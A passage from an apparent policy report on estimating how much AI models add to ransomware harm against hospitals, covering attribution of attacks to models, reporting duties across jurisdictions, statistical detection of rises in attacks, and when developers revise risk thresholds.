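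A few confirmed deaths are therefore consistent with an estimate of one or two deaths per attack, but they don't confirm it. Doctors could test the estimate by reviewing every death at a set of attacked hospitals and at similar hospitals that had no attack, without knowing which were which. Hiding this from them would be hard, because a switch to paper records shows which hospitals were attacked.

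### Connecting an attack with a model

The most direct evidence that criminals used a model is the developer's record of an account's requests and the model's replies. Anthropic could report the Claude extortion campaign because the requests went through its service. Such records are less useful when criminals disguise the purpose of their requests, spread the work over several accounts or switch between AI companies. The developer may also see questions about a network without learning whether an attack followed.

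Developers have no such records when criminals run an open-weight model on their own computers. If criminals used open-weight models in 30 of 50 hospital attacks and monitored services in another five, developers could find at most five of the attacks in their records. If traced attacks fall after a developer tightens its safeguards, criminals may have given up or moved to an open-weight model.

Security specialists can also examine the ransomware left on a hospital's machines. A program that contacts an AI service during an attack may contain the service's address or an access key. But a model can help at earlier stages, such as choosing a victim, writing a convincing email or finding a security flaw, without leaving a trace in the program. Developers also rent ransomware to affiliates. If a developer used AI to write the program, the same traces will appear in attacks by many affiliates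 who never used AI themselves.

Police can learn much more from a seized computer, which may hold an open model and a history of its use. But arrests are slow and depend on where the suspects live. The Düsseldorf attackers remain unknown, and Qilin is based in Russia. The criminals police catch may also be more careless than others, which makes their habits a poor guide to how other criminals work.

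All this evidence concerns whether attackers used AI, while a harm limit depends on uplift, the harm that AI added. Account records and hard drives can't show whether an attack would have succeeded without AI, so investigators have to judge that themselves. Suppose they find signs of AI in 20 of 50 hospital attacks and judge that 15 of those 20 would have succeeded without it. AI then added five attacks, or ten deaths at two per attack, which is one developer's whole yearly allowance in the worked rule. If they had judged that only ten would have succeeded anyway, AI would have added 20 deaths.

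Comparing attack rates before and after a model's release doesn't require tracing anyone, and it includes attackers who use open weights. But a widely available model reaches criminals everywhere at about the same time, so there are no unaffected hospitals to compare against. Police raids, new software flaws and rival models can also change the rate in the same months.

Researchers could partly solve this by comparing kinds of attack. If a model is very good at exploiting software flaws but helps little with stealing passwords, break-ins through flaws should rise faster than break-ins with stolen passwords. Researchers would need to know how the attackers got into each hospital, and they could still confuse one model's effect with that of a similar model released at the same time.

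If a patient's death has a 17 percent chance of being due to the attack, and the attack had a 10 percent chance of depending on AI, the chance that AI led to the death is 10 percent of 17 percent, or 1.7 percent. Regulators who waited for a death they could trace to a model would almost never act.

### What hospitals and developers must report

The table gives the main duties in December 2026. Hospitals and developers send their reports to different authorities.

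| | Hospitals | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Breaches of health data affecting 500 or more people, within 60 days | California: critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |
| European Union | Significant cyber incidents: a warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Data breaches within 72 hours | Serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Code of Practice, within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 10 days for a death |
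| United Kingdom | Incidents with a significant effect on essential services, and data breaches, within 72 hours | No general legal duty |

A 2022 American law, CIRCIA, sets shorter reporting deadlines of 72 hours for serious attacks on critical infrastructure and 24 hours for ransom payments, but they apply to hospitals only once a CISA rule is in force. In Germany, the rules that Teichmann describes required only the largest hospitals, about 5 to 10 percent of the total, to report serious IT failures to the national cybersecurity agency. The EU's newer NIS2 directive generally covers hospitals with at least 50 staff.

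American breach reports count the people whose data criminals may have seen, but not the patients whose treatment suffered. British rules come closer to measuring harm. Their top two categories for health incidents are excess fatalities and excess casualties, and the third is potential clinical harm to more than 50 patients. The Record's *Official UK records confirm cyberattacks put NHS patients at risk* reports 2024 figures obtained through a freedom-of-information request, which include two incidents in the third category, one of them probably Synnovis, and none in the top two.

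A month after that article, King's confirmed its patient's death. The official figures may still be right, since a death with several causes may not qualify as an excess fatality. But anyone using them to check a threshold would have counted no deaths. England's health safety investigator also told The Record that it had not specifically investigated the effects of cyberattacks.

AI developers' reporting duties don't cover much of what a hospital threshold would need. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes attacks that a gang runs itself, so a developer that found such an attack in its records would probably not have to report it under California law. The EU's duty is broader, but the deadlines in the Code of Practice start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Hospitals usually can't tell the developer, because they don't know whether its model was involved.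 Companies that publish open weights are even less likely to find out.

Evidence about patients also arrives slowly. The NHS in south-east London collected harm figures every quarter and published the first ones five months after the Synnovis attack. The death became public after a year. According to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident*, Synnovis took more than a year to work out whose data the criminals had stolen. Another NHS trust confirmed only in June 2026 that its patients' data had been stolen too (Scroxton, 2026, *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*). The Minnesota team published its final results more than four years after the last attack in its data. By the time such evidence appears, a developer will have replaced the model in question several times.

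### How large a rise could one year of data show?

Counts of attacks are available much sooner than counts of deaths. Suppose ransomware has hit an average of 50 hospital organisations a year, over enough years to establish that average well. If the attacks are independent, the yearly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √50, or about seven. A count of 63 or more would happen by chance in about 4 percent of years, so 63 is a reasonable alarm level.

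| True average after the release | Rise | Chance of a count of 63 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 4% |
| 55 | 10% | 16% |
| 60 | 20% | 37% |
| 65 | 30% | 61% |
| 70 | 40% | 81% |
| 75 | 50% | 93% |

Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. At 50 attacks a year, twelve months of data give that chance only if attacks rise by about 40 percent or more. If one developer used its full allowance of five extra attacks, the alarm would go off 16 percent of the time. If five developers each used their full allowance, the average would rise to 75 attacks a year and the alarm would almost certainly go off. Attack counts could therefore test the shared limit of 50 deaths a year, but not a single developer's share of it.

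A rise in attacks is harder to detect in real conditions. If the only baseline is a single earlier year with 50 attacks, the rise has to be nearly 60 percent to be detectable. Attacks also cluster, because one gang may hit several hospitals in a campaign. If clustering doubles the variance, the detectable rise is about 54 percent even with a well-established baseline. With that baseline and no clustering, three years of data would lower the detectable rise to about 21 percent, but many more models would be on the market by then.

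A change in deaths per attack would be harder to detect. Fifty attacks would involve about 3,700 Medicare patients, fewer than in the Minnesota study, so the standard error would rise from 0.44 to about 0.54 percentage points. The difference would be statistically significant only if the new estimate were nearly twice the old one.

### When to revise the threshold

A developer can learn from these counts only if it publishes its forecast before the release. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage but yearly figures show no change, which would be a clear reason for a review. They also acknowledge having little data on harm directly linked to AI.

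The absence of predicted harm is informative only if the harm would have been visible had it occurred. If a developer forecast 75 hospital attacks in a year and 48 happened, the forecast was almost certainly too high, because chance would produce a count that low in fewer than one year in a thousand. If the developer forecast 55, a count of 48 would be unremarkable, because chance would produce 48 or fewer attacks in about one year in five.

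Even a clear shortfall may not justify a looser threshold, because the safeguards may have worked, hospitals may have improved their defences, or victims may have reported fewer attacks. A low count recorded while only vetted customers have access is also weak evidence of what would happen if the developer published the weights.

Other signs point to a particular number in the calculation that needs changing:

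- Investigators trace several attacks to a model whose test results were below the trigger. The assumed link between test results and attacks is then too weak.
- More criminals get past identity checks than the developer assumed, so the release factor is too low.
- Hospital outages become much longer or shorter, which changes the likely number of deaths per attack.
- Attacks fall after a large police operation, so the old baseline overstates what would happen without AI.
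- Patients die in ways that the estimate left out, as at King's, where the attackers had disabled a laboratory company and not the hospital itself.

Less evidence should be needed to tighten a threshold than to loosen one, because a developer can relax a restriction later but can't recall published weights. Suppose a developer forecasts that its model will add five hospital attacks in a year, and investigators attribute four to it in the first three months. If the forecast were right, four or more would happen by chance in about 4 percent of three-month periods. The developer should tighten its safeguards without waiting for the full year's count.
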